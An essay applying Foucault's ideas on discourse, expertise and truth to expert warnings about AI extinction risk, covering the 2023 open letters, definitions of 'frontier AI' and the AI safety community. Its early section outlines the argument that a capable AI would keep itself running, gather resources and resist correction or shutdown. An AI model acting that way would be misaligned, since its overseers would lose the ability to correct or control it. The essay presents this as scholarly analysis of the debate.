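# Foucault's tools for analysing expert talk about AI risk: discourse, genealogy and power-knowledge

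## Foucault's questions and the talk about AI extinction risk

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who studied how some statements come to count as knowledge and some people come to count as experts. His best-known books deal with madness, hospitals, prisons and sexuality. He died decades before the current debate about artificial intelligence, but critics and scholars have since applied his ideas to the warning, from researchers and company heads among others, that advanced AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction. The people who give this warning want to know how likely the disaster is and how to prevent it. Someone who reads them with Foucault in mind first asks how such a claim became respectable and what happens when respected people make it.

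### Foucault's life and work

Foucault came from a family of surgeons in Poitiers, studied philosophy and psychology, and worked for a time in a Parisian mental hospital. His doctoral thesis, a history of madness, came out in 1961. From 1970 until his death he held a chair at the Collège de France, where his only duty was to give a yearly course of lectures on his current research. He also campaigned for prisoners in the early 1970s. Many of the texts that scholars now draw on are his Collège lectures. Foucault had asked that nothing be published after his death, but his estate let editors print the lectures because he had allowed people to record them.

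According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault (1926–1984)*, Foucault insisted towards the end of his life that all his work belonged to a single project, a historical investigation of how truth is produced. Gary Gutting and Johanna Oksala, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003), contrast his aim with Immanuel Kant's. Kant asked which seemingly accidental features of human thought are necessary, while Foucault asked which seemingly necessary things could have turned out otherwise.

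Commentators usually sort Foucault's work into three phases. In the 1960s he practised archaeology, looking for rules beyond those of grammar and logic that speakers follow without being aware of them, and that limit what people in a given period can think and say about a subject. This method let him compare periods and show that people had once thought very differently about madness or language, and apparently just as well. He could not explain why one way of thinking gave way to another, and genealogy, his method of the 1970s, was meant to fill that gap. A genealogist traces a practice back through the mundane and often inglorious events that shaped it, as Foucault did for the prison in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), and pays close attention to power. In the 1980s Foucault moved to Greek and Roman ethics and to the ancient ideal of frank speech, *parrhesia*, in which a speaker tells the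 truth at some risk to himself.

The scheme is useful but a little misleading. The encyclopedia entry *Foucault, Michel (1926–1984)* calls it controversial, and Foucault did not give up archaeology when he took up genealogy. He used archaeology to find out how a system of thought was structured and genealogy to find out how it came about.

### What "discourse" means

Foucault used "discourse" to mean a body of statements that obey shared rules about what can be said, by whom and about what, whereas in everyday English it means a conversation or a learned speech. Psychiatry was his first example and is still the easiest to understand.

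On Foucault's account, people in the Renaissance might have thought that a man who heard voices was in touch with mysterious forces of cosmic tragedy. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, they saw him as someone who had renounced reason, and the authorities locked many such people away. By the nineteenth century, they saw him as mentally ill, and a doctor had the right to pronounce on his condition. The voices may have been the same all along, but what people thought they were talking about had changed, and so had who could speak about it with authority.

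Older histories described the last step as a liberation, in which the reformers Philippe Pinel in France and the Tuke family in England freed the mad from ignorance and brutality. According to Psychiatric Times' *Michel Foucault's Madness and Civilization*, Foucault instead described the reformers' work as "a gigantic moral imprisonment", in which subtler and more constant control replaced crude force. He argued that the idea that madness is an illness, which doctors presented as a discovery, owed a great deal to their social and moral commitments.

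A discourse in this sense is wider than an academic field. In *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969), Foucault remarked that the discourse psychiatry made visible also ran through legal texts, literature, political decisions and everyday opinions. Studying the discourse of AI risk his way therefore means reading newspapers and government committee minutes as well as technical papers.

Foucault should not be read as saying that mental illness was only words. When he turned from madness to ordinary medicine in *The Birth of the Clinic* (1963), he proposed to follow the development of medical language without passing judgement on the diseases that doctors meant by it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. This was a choice of method, and it does not deny that diseases such as tuberculosis are real.

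### The warnings about AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship from which it could never recover. Speakers on all sides use the term loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found writers treating "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. They restricted "existential" to extinction because most of the public argument is about that. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the first of the two warnings described below.

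Swoboda and colleagues lay out the argument for losing control of AI in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and a machine that pursues a badly specified goal may do great harm, much as King Midas starved after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. Whatever its final goal, a capable system would have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and protect its goal from alteration, because these things help with almost any aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system that could improve its own intelligence might then do so repeatedly, with each round making the next easier, until it far surpassed human beings. If its makers noticed that it was not doing what they had meant and tried to correct it or switch it off, it would resist, and by then it would be able to out-plan them. This last step depends on the runaway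 improvement having already happened, and many people who accept the first step doubt that it ever will.

Alignment is the effort to prevent this by making AI systems pursue the goals that their makers or users intend. The word was a specialist term until quite recently. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a University of Nottingham blog post surveying the British press, Nerlich (2023) writes that when she began drafting it she knew "alignment" only in connection with car tyres, but a little later she was seeing the word everywhere.

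Two documents from the spring of 2023 did most to bring the argument to a general public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March that reached the press a week later. The institute is a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Fortune, 2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The organisers clarified two days after the press coverage began that the signatories did not want all AI research to stop (*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, 2023). Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Stuart Russell, a professor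 of computer science at Berkeley (Computing, *1000 researchers, CEOs*). Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). About 1,100 people had signed when the press first reported on the letter, and the institute's page later showed 31,810 signatures.

The letter's drafters worried about propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs as well as about "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. To support the claim of profound risk, they cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote that paper, is one of the most prominent critics of the preoccupation with extinction.

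Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence text without that mixture, the *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Among them were Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they pointed to signatories who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear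 technology, and noted that no leader from Meta had signed.

The warnings continued after that season, and the demands grew. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. By 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures, more than four times the total for the pause letter, although a signature on a public web form is weak evidence of expert opinion. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 shifts the emphasis, warning of companies replacing people in ever more roles and of power collecting in unaccountable institutions.

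Gebru and some human rights advocates hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions and the erosion of privacy, and they suspect the motives of people who invest in AI while warning against it. Others doubt the prediction of extinction. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called it "very unlikely and speculative", and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was similarly sceptical of futuristic forecasts.

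### Three questions about one claim

Some people claim that an advanced AI system could escape human control. One can ask whether this is true, how it became something respected people can say, and what effects saying it has. Public debate often treats these as one question.

Whether AI poses an extinction risk depends on the steps set out above: whether developers can specify goals well enough, whether capable systems resist correction, and whether runaway self-improvement is possible. Engineers and philosophers study these questions with experiments and arguments. The signatures are only indirect evidence. A layperson has some reason to give weight to what Hinton and Bengio think about neural networks, but even eminent researchers have no measurements of the future.

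Historians can trace how the claim became sayable. Nerlich recounts that when Tallinn and two others founded a centre at Cambridge in 2012 to study existential risks, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement of the same worry, which institutes, books and better machines had made more credible over the previous decade. In the preface to the statement, staff at the Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to remove this obstacle and show how many experts shared the concern. A forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the topic "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that the public regards as acceptable. This is an awkward case for Foucault's archaeology, which concerns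 rules that speakers follow without noticing, because these speakers had noticed at least one of the rules and set out to change it.

One effect of the statement is to suggest a remedy, because it compares AI risk with nuclear war, and nations already have treaties and agencies for nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, drew the same parallel and asked for the same level of international effort. Critics see other effects. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 editorial in *Nature* which argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations and hands the debate on regulation to a narrow group of executives. They ask for evidence of these effects. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find nothing to show that fear of extinction caused this, and they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of both the money and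 the fear. Uuk's employer has a stake in that conclusion. Their demand for evidence is still fair, because a claim about a warning's effects can be wrong, like the warning itself.

Whether a warning is true does not determine its effects, since people can profit from giving a true warning and a false one can lead to good laws. Foucault's tools are made for studying the history and effects of such claims, and few of his readers would deny that they are useful for this. The disagreement is over how much the results bear on whether a claim is true.

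Foucault's own books differ in how far they discredit the sciences they study. Gutting and Oksala, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, read his histories as undermining claims to scientific truth by exposing the accidents and interests behind them. On their reading, his book on madness does this to psychiatry with some force, but his book on clinical medicine is much gentler. They suppose this is because medicine, unlike psychiatry, contains a large core of objective truth and so leaves less to criticise. If they are right, the history alone did not discredit psychiatry. Foucault also relied on a judgement about how good the science was, and he needed something besides the history to reach it.

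Talk of AI extinction fits neither model neatly. Its claims are about how a machine would behave, not about human nature, so they are closer to a doctor's account of an infected lung than to a diagnosis of madness. But a doctor can examine the lung, while nobody has observed the loss of control that the signatories fear. Their claim therefore depends much more on the judgement of experts, and Foucault spent his career studying how people come to have that kind of authority.

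## How a discourse forms its objects and its experts

Foucault gave his fullest account of how experts acquire their subject matter and standing in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969). In it he tried to explain the method behind his three earlier histories, on madness, hospital medicine and the human sciences. The book is difficult and often tentative, and he warns that he has no proof that the new units he proposes will match existing fields such as medicine or economics.

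Foucault's term "archaeology" is partly a play on words. Historians used to ask what a document's author meant and whether he was sincere or well informed. An archaeologist who digs up a wall cannot question its builders, and must work out how the pieces relate to one another. Foucault thought historians had begun to treat texts more like that wall, and he wanted to do the same in the history of thought.

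### Statements and formations

Foucault's smallest unit is the statement, which he defines mostly by saying what it is not. A table of plant species by Linnaeus consists of statements but contains hardly any sentences. To a logician, "No one heard" and "It is true that no one heard" express the same proposition, but a reader who finds the latter at the start of a novel knows that somebody is arguing, with himself or with another person. The letters A, Z, E, R, T on the keys of a French typewriter are not a statement, but they become one when a typing manual lists them to show the order of the keyboard.

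On the account in *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, a string of signs becomes a statement when it meets four conditions:

- It needs a domain in which the things it mentions could exist. "The golden mountain is in California" fails as geography but might be true inside a novel.
- It needs a position for a speaker. Anyone can occupy the position from which one asserts a theorem, but only the mathematician himself can explain in the preface why he wrote the book.
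- It needs other statements around it, which it repeats, answers or makes possible.
- It needs a material form with the right standing. Every copy of a book of poems contains the same statements, while an exact copy of a will is not the will.

The same words can therefore make different statements. Foucault's examples are "the earth is round" before and after Copernicus, and "dreams fulfil desires" in Plato and in Freud. The 2023 statement on extinction would be another example, since a character in a 1995 novel could have said the same words without any minister having to respond.

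Foucault then asked what holds a large group of statements together, so that we can speak of psychiatry or economics. He considered and rejected four answers, including a shared object, a shared style and a shared set of concepts. Psychiatrists might all be talking about madness, but the illnesses they described changed so much in the century after Philippe Pinel that "we are not dealing with the same madmen". Nineteenth-century doctors might have shared a style of exact description, but they also made ethical choices and drew up regulations, and the microscope changed what they could describe. Grammarians might have shared a fixed stock of concepts, but in the eighteenth century they added ideas that contradicted the older ones.

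That left shared themes, such as evolution. Diderot and Darwin both thought that species change, but Diderot's contemporaries pictured a continuous chain of related species, while Darwin's analysed separate groups interacting with their surroundings. Foucault found the reverse in eighteenth-century economics. The Physiocrats, who saw farmland as the most important part of the economy, disagreed with their opponents about where value came from, but both sides defined money and explained prices in the same way.

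Objects, styles, concepts and themes all varied, and Foucault proposed to look for a pattern in how they varied. Where one can describe such a pattern, he speaks of a "discursive formation", a term he chose because "science", "theory" and "ideology" carried too many assumptions. The "rules of formation" are the conditions that govern its elements.

Bitter opponents can therefore belong to the same formation. A company head who promises a superintelligence that will cure diseases and a campaigner who wants to prohibit it may agree on what a superintelligence would be, much as the economists agreed about money. Timnit Gebru, who objects to the preoccupation with extinction, disagrees with the starting point they share.

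### Objects: the example of madness

For each of the four elements, Foucault asks what made its particular range possible. He answers most fully for objects, using the example of nineteenth-century psychiatry, when psychiatrists suddenly had many new things to study, including sexual deviations, hypnosis and criminality.

Foucault looks first for the surfaces of emergence, the places where a difference between people first shows up as a problem. In the nineteenth century these included the family, the workplace and the religious community. Each had its own norms and tolerated some deviation from them, but past a certain point its members wanted the person excluded and turned to medicine for an explanation. Art, sexuality and the penal system became new surfaces in the same period.

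Foucault next describes the authorities of delimitation, the people and institutions with the standing to decide what counts as madness. Doctors became the chief authority. Judges also had a say, through notions such as diminished responsibility, and so did priests, who distinguished mystics from the sick, and literary critics.

The grids of specification are the systems specialists use to divide the object into kinds. Psychiatrists could sort madness by the faculties of the soul, by the organs of the body, or by the stages of a patient's life.

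Foucault immediately calls this list inadequate, because what psychiatry studied depended on how psychiatrists related these things to one another. Families did not deliver ready-made patients to them, and courts did not find a neurosis behind a crime and pass it on. He argues that criminals became an object for psychiatry because doctors fitted their own decisions together with those of the courts. Doctors accepted the judge's right to say what the crime was and what punishment it deserved, and claimed for themselves the right to explain where the crime came from and how responsible the accused had been. They also related the police interrogation to the medical questionnaire, and the prison to the hospital. Foucault grants that stricter policing and bourgeois morality also played a part, but he denies that they could have produced the new objects by themselves.

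### Speakers, concepts and strategies

Foucault calls the ways of speaking that a formation allows "enunciative modalities". These are speaking positions, which he examines by asking three questions about the doctor.

Medical statements cannot come from just anybody, and part of their effect depends on who makes them. A doctor has the right to make them because he has qualifications, a legal licence, and settled relations with the state, the courts and the patient who pays him.

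Foucault asks from which institutional sites a doctor speaks, and lists the hospital, private practice, the laboratory, and the "library" of published cases and statistics. Private practice counted for more than the hospital in the eighteenth century, when doctors thought that diseases showed their true form in the patient's home. The hospital overtook it when doctors began to compare many patients and work out frequencies.

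Foucault asks what position the doctor takes towards the object. The doctor may question the patient, listen, look, touch, or use an instrument to examine the tissues below the surface.

Foucault used these questions to argue against the usual story of how modern clinical medicine began. Doctors had performed autopsies long before 1800, and Austria and Italy already had teaching hospitals. Modern clinical medicine began, he argued, when doctors brought their status, the hospital and the new ways of looking into one working relation.

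The questions apply imperfectly to AI. Nobody needs a licence to warn about extinction, so a speaker's right to do so rests on less formal things such as prizes, citations and a post at a well-known laboratory. The sites matter because a company can test a model before anyone outside has seen it. The third question, about the speaker's position, is the most revealing. A researcher who reports how a model behaved in a test speaks as an observer. The same researcher forecasting human extinction no longer speaks as one, though the audience may not notice the change.

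To study concepts, Foucault looks at how writers in a field arrange, combine and rework statements. He asks which earlier statements they feel bound to take up. The Renaissance naturalist Aldrovandi, writing about monsters, collected everything people had seen, heard or read in the poets, and the naturalists of Linnaeus's time would have rejected most of it. Foucault also asks what writers borrow from other fields as a model or an analogy. The 2023 statement on extinction does this when it sets AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

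Strategies are the theories and themes that a formation leaves people free to choose among. Foucault admits that he worked these out least. His book on madness had dealt mainly with objects, the one on clinical medicine with speakers and *The Order of Things* with concepts, and he left a full treatment of strategies for a later study. He says the choice depends partly on who controls a discourse and how people use it outside the field. Economic discourse, for example, was never common property, and governments and merchants used it every day. Yet he refuses to treat a theory as "the hypocritical translation of an interest". He thought that political economy served the bourgeoisie and carried the marks of that, but that this was not enough reason to regard all of it as mistaken. His argument therefore does not support dismissing warnings about AI merely because AI companies make them.

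### Four thresholds

A formation can cross four thresholds, and Foucault is careful to say that these are not stages every field must pass through in turn.

| Threshold | What a discourse has when it crosses it |
|---|---|
| Positivity | A single system for forming its statements is at work |
| Epistemologization | Some of its statements claim standards of verification and coherence, and act as a model or test for the rest |
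| Scientificity | Its statements also obey formal laws for constructing propositions |
| Formalization | It can state its own axioms and build on them |

Psychopathology crossed the threshold of epistemologization with Pinel and his contemporaries, long after its practice had become regular. Mathematics crossed all four of Foucault's thresholds at once, so he thinks it is a bad model for the history of any other science. Talk of extinction from AI has probably reached epistemologization, since its researchers claim standards of evidence and use them to judge looser talk. This doesn't show that they meet those standards, because Foucault's definition also covers people who claim them and fail.

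### "Frontier AI" as a test case

The phrase "frontier AI" is a good test case for these ideas because it went from loose use in journalism to official policy in about five years. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post published shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, traces the early part of that history using dictionaries, a news database and an index of scientific articles.

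"Frontier" as an adjective for advanced technology goes back at least to 1955, when an American military magazine used it to describe guided missiles. The term "frontier AI" appeared in the news around 2018, often in Chinese sources and with no suggestion of danger. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported a minister's plan to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". Scientific articles began using the term in 2019, the first of them by Chinese authors writing about medicine.

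In July 2023 the meaning of "frontier AI" changed. Markus Anderljung and a large group of co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, defined it as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. (Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) Four days later Anderljung and two colleagues published a slightly different definition for the Center for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and gave examples of dangerous capabilities, such as designing chemical weapons and evading human control. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum and defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, without mentioning danger.

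The British government had announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its definition of frontier AI matched the one from the Center for the Governance of AI. At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration chose wording closer to the companies'. They defined the frontier as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models at the time, and added certain narrower systems that could cause harm.

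The surfaces of emergence are the fields named in the examples: weapons control, computer security, public debate and the control of machines. Each already had norms and people whose job was to worry about violations. The authorities of delimitation are a policy institute, a handful of companies and a government department. The grid sorts AI systems by how capable they are. A program that wrongly turns down job applicants falls outside the category however many people it harms, unless it is also among the most capable. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible AI who took part in the summit, made roughly this complaint, and he and others discussed policing, workers' rights and the climate at a fringe event instead.

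Much of this can be shown without Foucault. Stilgoe had said that OpenAI coined the term, but a search of old newspapers is enough to show that others used it earlier. Making Science Public also described the turn from promise to danger without referring to formations. Stilgoe saw what the category left out while the government was still planning the summit, so that observation hardly depended on archaeology either.

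Under the July definition, the claim that frontier AI could be dangerous is true by definition, because a harmless model would not qualify. Under the summit's definition, the same words refer to a general-purpose model, and the claim could be false. Foucault's question about what objects a statement can refer to therefore shows that people were making two different statements, where a history of the word would record one term with two similar definitions. The governments also tied the summit's category to "today's" best models, so a system can drop out of it without anyone changing the system.

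The example is limited because its documents cover a few years, while Foucault's studies covered a century or more. "Frontier AI" is also one object within a wider discourse, not a formation by itself. Finally, the blog's searches cannot rule out earlier uses in other languages.

### Forming an object and making a thing

Foucault's most quoted formula in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* is that discourses are "practices that systematically form the objects of which they speak". For most of the book, he is explaining how something like madness became an object that doctors could examine, classify and disagree about. This is a narrower claim than the one readers often take from the formula, that experts create the things they talk about. He sets aside the question of who was really mad in a given period, though he allows that someone could write that history, which he calls a history of the referent.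 He notes in a footnote that he wrote this passage against a theme of his own book on madness.

He does not always keep to this. He also writes that everything people said in naming and explaining mental illness "constituted" it, which sounds as if nothing had been there before. That stronger reading is plainly wrong for AI, because whether any system can evade human control depends on the system. Anderljung and his co-authors formed a category in July 2023, and no model gained or lost an ability when they published.

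The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, who learned a good deal from Foucault, argued in *Making Up People* (1986) that some classifications change the people they describe. Camels and microbes behave the same whatever we call them, but people can learn how others classify them and act on it. Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality, which doctors rarely diagnosed before the 1970s. Once psychiatrists and television had made it familiar, many more unhappy people showed the symptoms, and the symptoms grew more elaborate, so psychiatrists had to revise their account. Hacking called this a looping effect. The effect requires clinics, experts and patients who have heard of the diagnosis, as well as a word for it. The patients' distress could be entirely real throughout.

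Something like a loop is possible with frontier AI, chiefly through the companies. Four of them founded a body that uses the label within weeks of the July paper, and a firm that accepts the label may test, publish or lobby differently because of it. The models look more like microbes, with one complication that Hacking did not have to consider. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, including text about AI, so descriptions of AI systems could affect how later ones behave. Finding out how large that effect is would take experiments, since analysing the discourse could not settle it.

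### Can a regularity regulate itself?

Hubert Dreyfus and Paul Rabinow object to the rules themselves in *Michel Foucault: Beyond Structuralism and Hermeneutics*, whose first part is titled "The Illusion of Autonomous Discourse". A linguist who observes that English speakers put adjectives before nouns has described a regularity, but her description does not make anyone speak that way. She can explain the regularity by pointing to parents, teachers and habits. Foucault describes regularities in what psychiatrists wrote, but he also says that his rules lay down what speakers must relate to what, and that these rules operate anonymously on everyone who enters the field. Yet he denies that the rules come from the speakers' minds or that institutions impose them from outside. Dreyfus and Rabinow conclude that he is left with regularities that somehow regulate themselves.

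One can answer that Foucault never meant the rules as causes. David Webb's commentary on the book, which does not discuss Dreyfus and Rabinow on this point, traces Foucault's idea of a rule to French philosophy of mathematics and to Michel Serres's work on ancient atomism, where a rule is simply a regularity. On this view a formation is like a new definition in mathematics, which makes certain proofs possible without causing anybody to write them. Webb concedes that this is difficult, because Foucault needs a condition that is neither an ordinary historical cause nor a timeless requirement of thought, and those two seem to cover every possibility. The answer works for Foucault's remarks about what a discourse makes possible, but it is much less convincing for his claim that the rules dictate what speakers must do.

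A second answer draws on Foucault's pages on strategies, where he says that a discourse's "formative elements" include its restriction to one group and its uses in business and government. If so, people keep the rules going by controlling who may speak, and they have reasons to go on as before. This answer is easier to believe, but it gives up much of the independence he claimed for discourse elsewhere in the book. Dreyfus and Rabinow thought his later work, which paid attention to power and social practice, was better for giving it up.

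The objection is strongest when a historian's only evidence is a pattern across a century of texts. The definition of frontier AI is easier to trace. Anderljung and his colleagues published one in July, and two months later British officials were using nearly the same words, presumably because someone in the department had read it.

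## The difference between being true and being "in the true"

Foucault gave his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, *The Order of Discourse* (1970), on 2 December 1970. Rupert Swyer's English translation is titled *The Discourse on Language* (1971). *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, published the year before the lecture, had left readers wondering who or what keeps the rules of a discourse in force. The lecture was more concrete. In it, Foucault proposed that every society controls what people say, because speech is powerful and unpredictable, and he listed the ways it does so. Some controls shut speech out, some work inside a field of knowledge, and others decide who may speak.

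### What a society shuts out

Prohibition is the most familiar control. Some subjects are taboo, some occasions call for a ritual, and on some matters only certain people have the right to speak. Foucault thought the restrictions of his own day were tightest around sexuality and politics.

He also described a division between reason and madness. From the Middle Ages on, a madman's word had no legal force, and he could not sign a valid contract. Yet people sometimes credited him with prophecy or with seeing what wiser people had missed. Either way, nobody listened to him as they would to other people, and Foucault claimed that no doctor before the end of the eighteenth century had thought to find out what such patients were saying. He did not think psychoanalysis had ended this division, since the analyst still listens as a doctor to a patient.

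Foucault discussed the will to truth at greater length than any other control on his list, though he admitted that including it was risky. Within a field, he said, the line between true and false is not arbitrary, and institutions cannot change it. But what people require of a true statement has changed over time. For the Greek poets of the sixth century BC, true speech was what the right person pronounced in the right ritual, and a prophecy could help to bring about the future it foretold. By Plato's time, truth depended on what the speech said and whether it matched its object. Much later, particularly in England, investigators came to expect knowledge to concern things they could observe, measure and classify, even before they had results. Schools, libraries and laboratories maintain such expectations, which also influence other institutions. Courts, for example, had once justified punishment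 by a theory of justice, but from the nineteenth century they also drew on psychology and medicine.

### How a field controls itself

Foucault thought fields of knowledge also regulate themselves, and the first method he described was commentary. People forget most of what is said at once, but they keep returning to a few texts, such as scriptures, laws and literary classics. A commentator may say something new only by presenting it as what the text meant all along.

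Another way of controlling discourse is to group writings under an author. In the Middle Ages, a scientific text needed a named author as a mark of its truth. Since the seventeenth century, scientists have used authors' names for little more than labelling a theorem or a syndrome, while the author has become more important in literature.

A discipline consists of objects, methods, definitions and accepted propositions that anyone with the training can use, and its members must be able to go on producing new propositions. Foucault insisted that it is not the sum of the truths about its subject. Botany contains errors, some of them useful, and leaves out many truths about plants. To belong to botany at the end of the seventeenth century, a proposition had to deal with a plant's visible structure, its resemblances to other plants or the mechanics of its fluids. A plant's symbolic meaning had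 been a proper topic a century earlier but no longer was. Nineteenth-century doctors likewise stopped accepting talk of overheated liquids and dried-out solids, although they still used metaphors, such as the irritation of tissues.

### Mendel

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, published his experiments on peas in 1866. He had crossed plants that differed in a single trait, such as the colour of their seeds, and counted the offspring over several generations. A trait that vanished in the first generation reappeared in about a quarter of the second. Few biologists noticed his work until 1900, when botanists who had reached similar results found his paper.

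Foucault's explanation is that Mendel was talking about something biologists did not yet have as an object of study. Mendel detached the hereditary trait from the species, and from the sex that transmits it, and followed it through an open-ended series of generations, where it came and went with statistical regularity. Studying traits this way required new concepts and a new theory. Charles Naudin had already suggested that hereditary traits are discrete, an idea that seemed odd but that biologists could treat as a puzzle. Some thirty years before Mendel, Matthias Schleiden had denied that plants have sexes. Foucault calls this claim "a disciplined error" because Schleiden was wrong but argued by the rules of biology, and he calls Mendel "a true monster" for being right without following them.

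Foucault argued that Mendel was not "in the true", a phrase he borrowed from the historian of science Georges Canguilhem. A proposition is "in the true" when it meets its discipline's conditions for being judged true or false.

Foucault says plainly that Mendel spoke the truth while his discipline ignored him, so he cannot mean that truth is whatever a discipline accepts, though people sometimes read him that way. But he could say that Mendel was right only because later biologists had vindicated him. A botanist in 1870 had no easy way to tell Mendel from people with worthless theories, who were outside biology too. Being ignored is therefore no evidence of being right, although people with unpopular theories like to compare themselves to Mendel.

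The neglect of Mendel's work also has more ordinary explanations. He published in the proceedings of a local society. When he later crossed hawkweeds, he did not get the same ratios, because hawkweeds mostly make seed without fertilisation, which nobody knew then. A botanist who had seen both sets of results had good reason to doubt him, whatever counted as a biological object at the time.

### Who may speak

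The remaining procedures apply to speakers. A ritual determines who may speak, in what setting and with what effect, as when a judge passes sentence. A "society of discourse" keeps knowledge within a closed circle. Foucault's historical example is the reciters of epic poems, whose audiences heard the poems but did not learn how to memorise them, and he thought technical and scientific secrets still worked in a similar way. A doctrine spreads to as many people as will accept it and binds them together. Its adherents judge speakers by their statements and can condemn them as heretics, while outsiders judge statements by the group they come from. Education in principle gives everybody access to every kind of discourse, but in practice access follows existing social divisions. Foucault granted that separating these procedures was artificial, since a school or a court combines several.

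### AI risk as a fringe subject

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Others had already made its argument, mainly on web forums and in a few small institutes, and most academics still kept their distance for some years after the book came out. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that they wrote the field off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compares their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

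This is a mild form of Foucault's division between reason and madness, in which the listener diagnoses the speaker and ignores the argument. The discipline of computer science was a different obstacle. According to a forum post, *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, computer scientists think an idea is worthless without formalism, proof or data. This complaint is also a fairly good description of what a claim needs to be "in the true" in computer science. A claim about a machine that nobody had built gave researchers nothing to measure, so they could reasonably ignore it, and they would have done so even if it were true.

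Journals did publish parts of the subject. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023, followed up citations from influential papers, and ended with 383 papers on AI safety. Publications had increased since 2016. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted data or data unlike the system's training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes corrigibility, or whether a machine will let people correct it. So the part of safety research closest to the extinction argument was the rarest in the journals. Because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the forums and most preprints, where much of that argument took place, their count measures what journals published rather than how much people were writing.

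### From the forums to the summit

Researchers who could not get their work into the journals, or did not want to, built their own venues. They posted on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, which admits authors who have won "significant trust" from existing members. Its moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough to qualify. This is close to a society of discourse, except that anybody can read what the members write. The researchers' exclusion from the journals was partly voluntary. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers gave him for not publishing in the usual places, and one was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

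In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping circles in AI safety had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The circles included effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. The study covers four of the community's activities: its forums and career advice, its forecasting, its safety research and its prize competitions. The researchers argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A prize competition might do this by producing papers while drawing in newcomers, who learn which questions the judges care about.

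Their paper opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models, and realises that the community behind her choices is also influencing governments. In this story, the book is rather like what Foucault called a primary text, which each new reader takes up and discusses. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that her team started in 2022, when a cryptocurrency fortune was paying for much of the community's growth.

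The evidence that the community is a doctrine is mixed. Ahmed kept meeting people who liked the community but did not accept all its ideas. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found the field more divided than outsiders tend to assume. Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that the community trains and keeps its members. They say much less about how far it changed officials' minds, which one could find out only by comparing what officials believe with what they would have believed without it.

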